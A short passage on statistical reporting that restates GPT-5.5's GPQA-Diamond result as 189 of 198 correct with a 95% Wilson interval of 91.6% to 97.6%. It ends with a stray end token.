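OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 95.5 ± 1.5% on GPQA-Diamond in the same assessment. Assuming one trial per question, a fuller report of that result would read, "GPT-5.5 answered 189 of 198 questions correctly in one trial each. Its estimated accuracy on questions written and selected in the same way is 95.5%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 91.6% to 97.6%, assuming the questions are independent."
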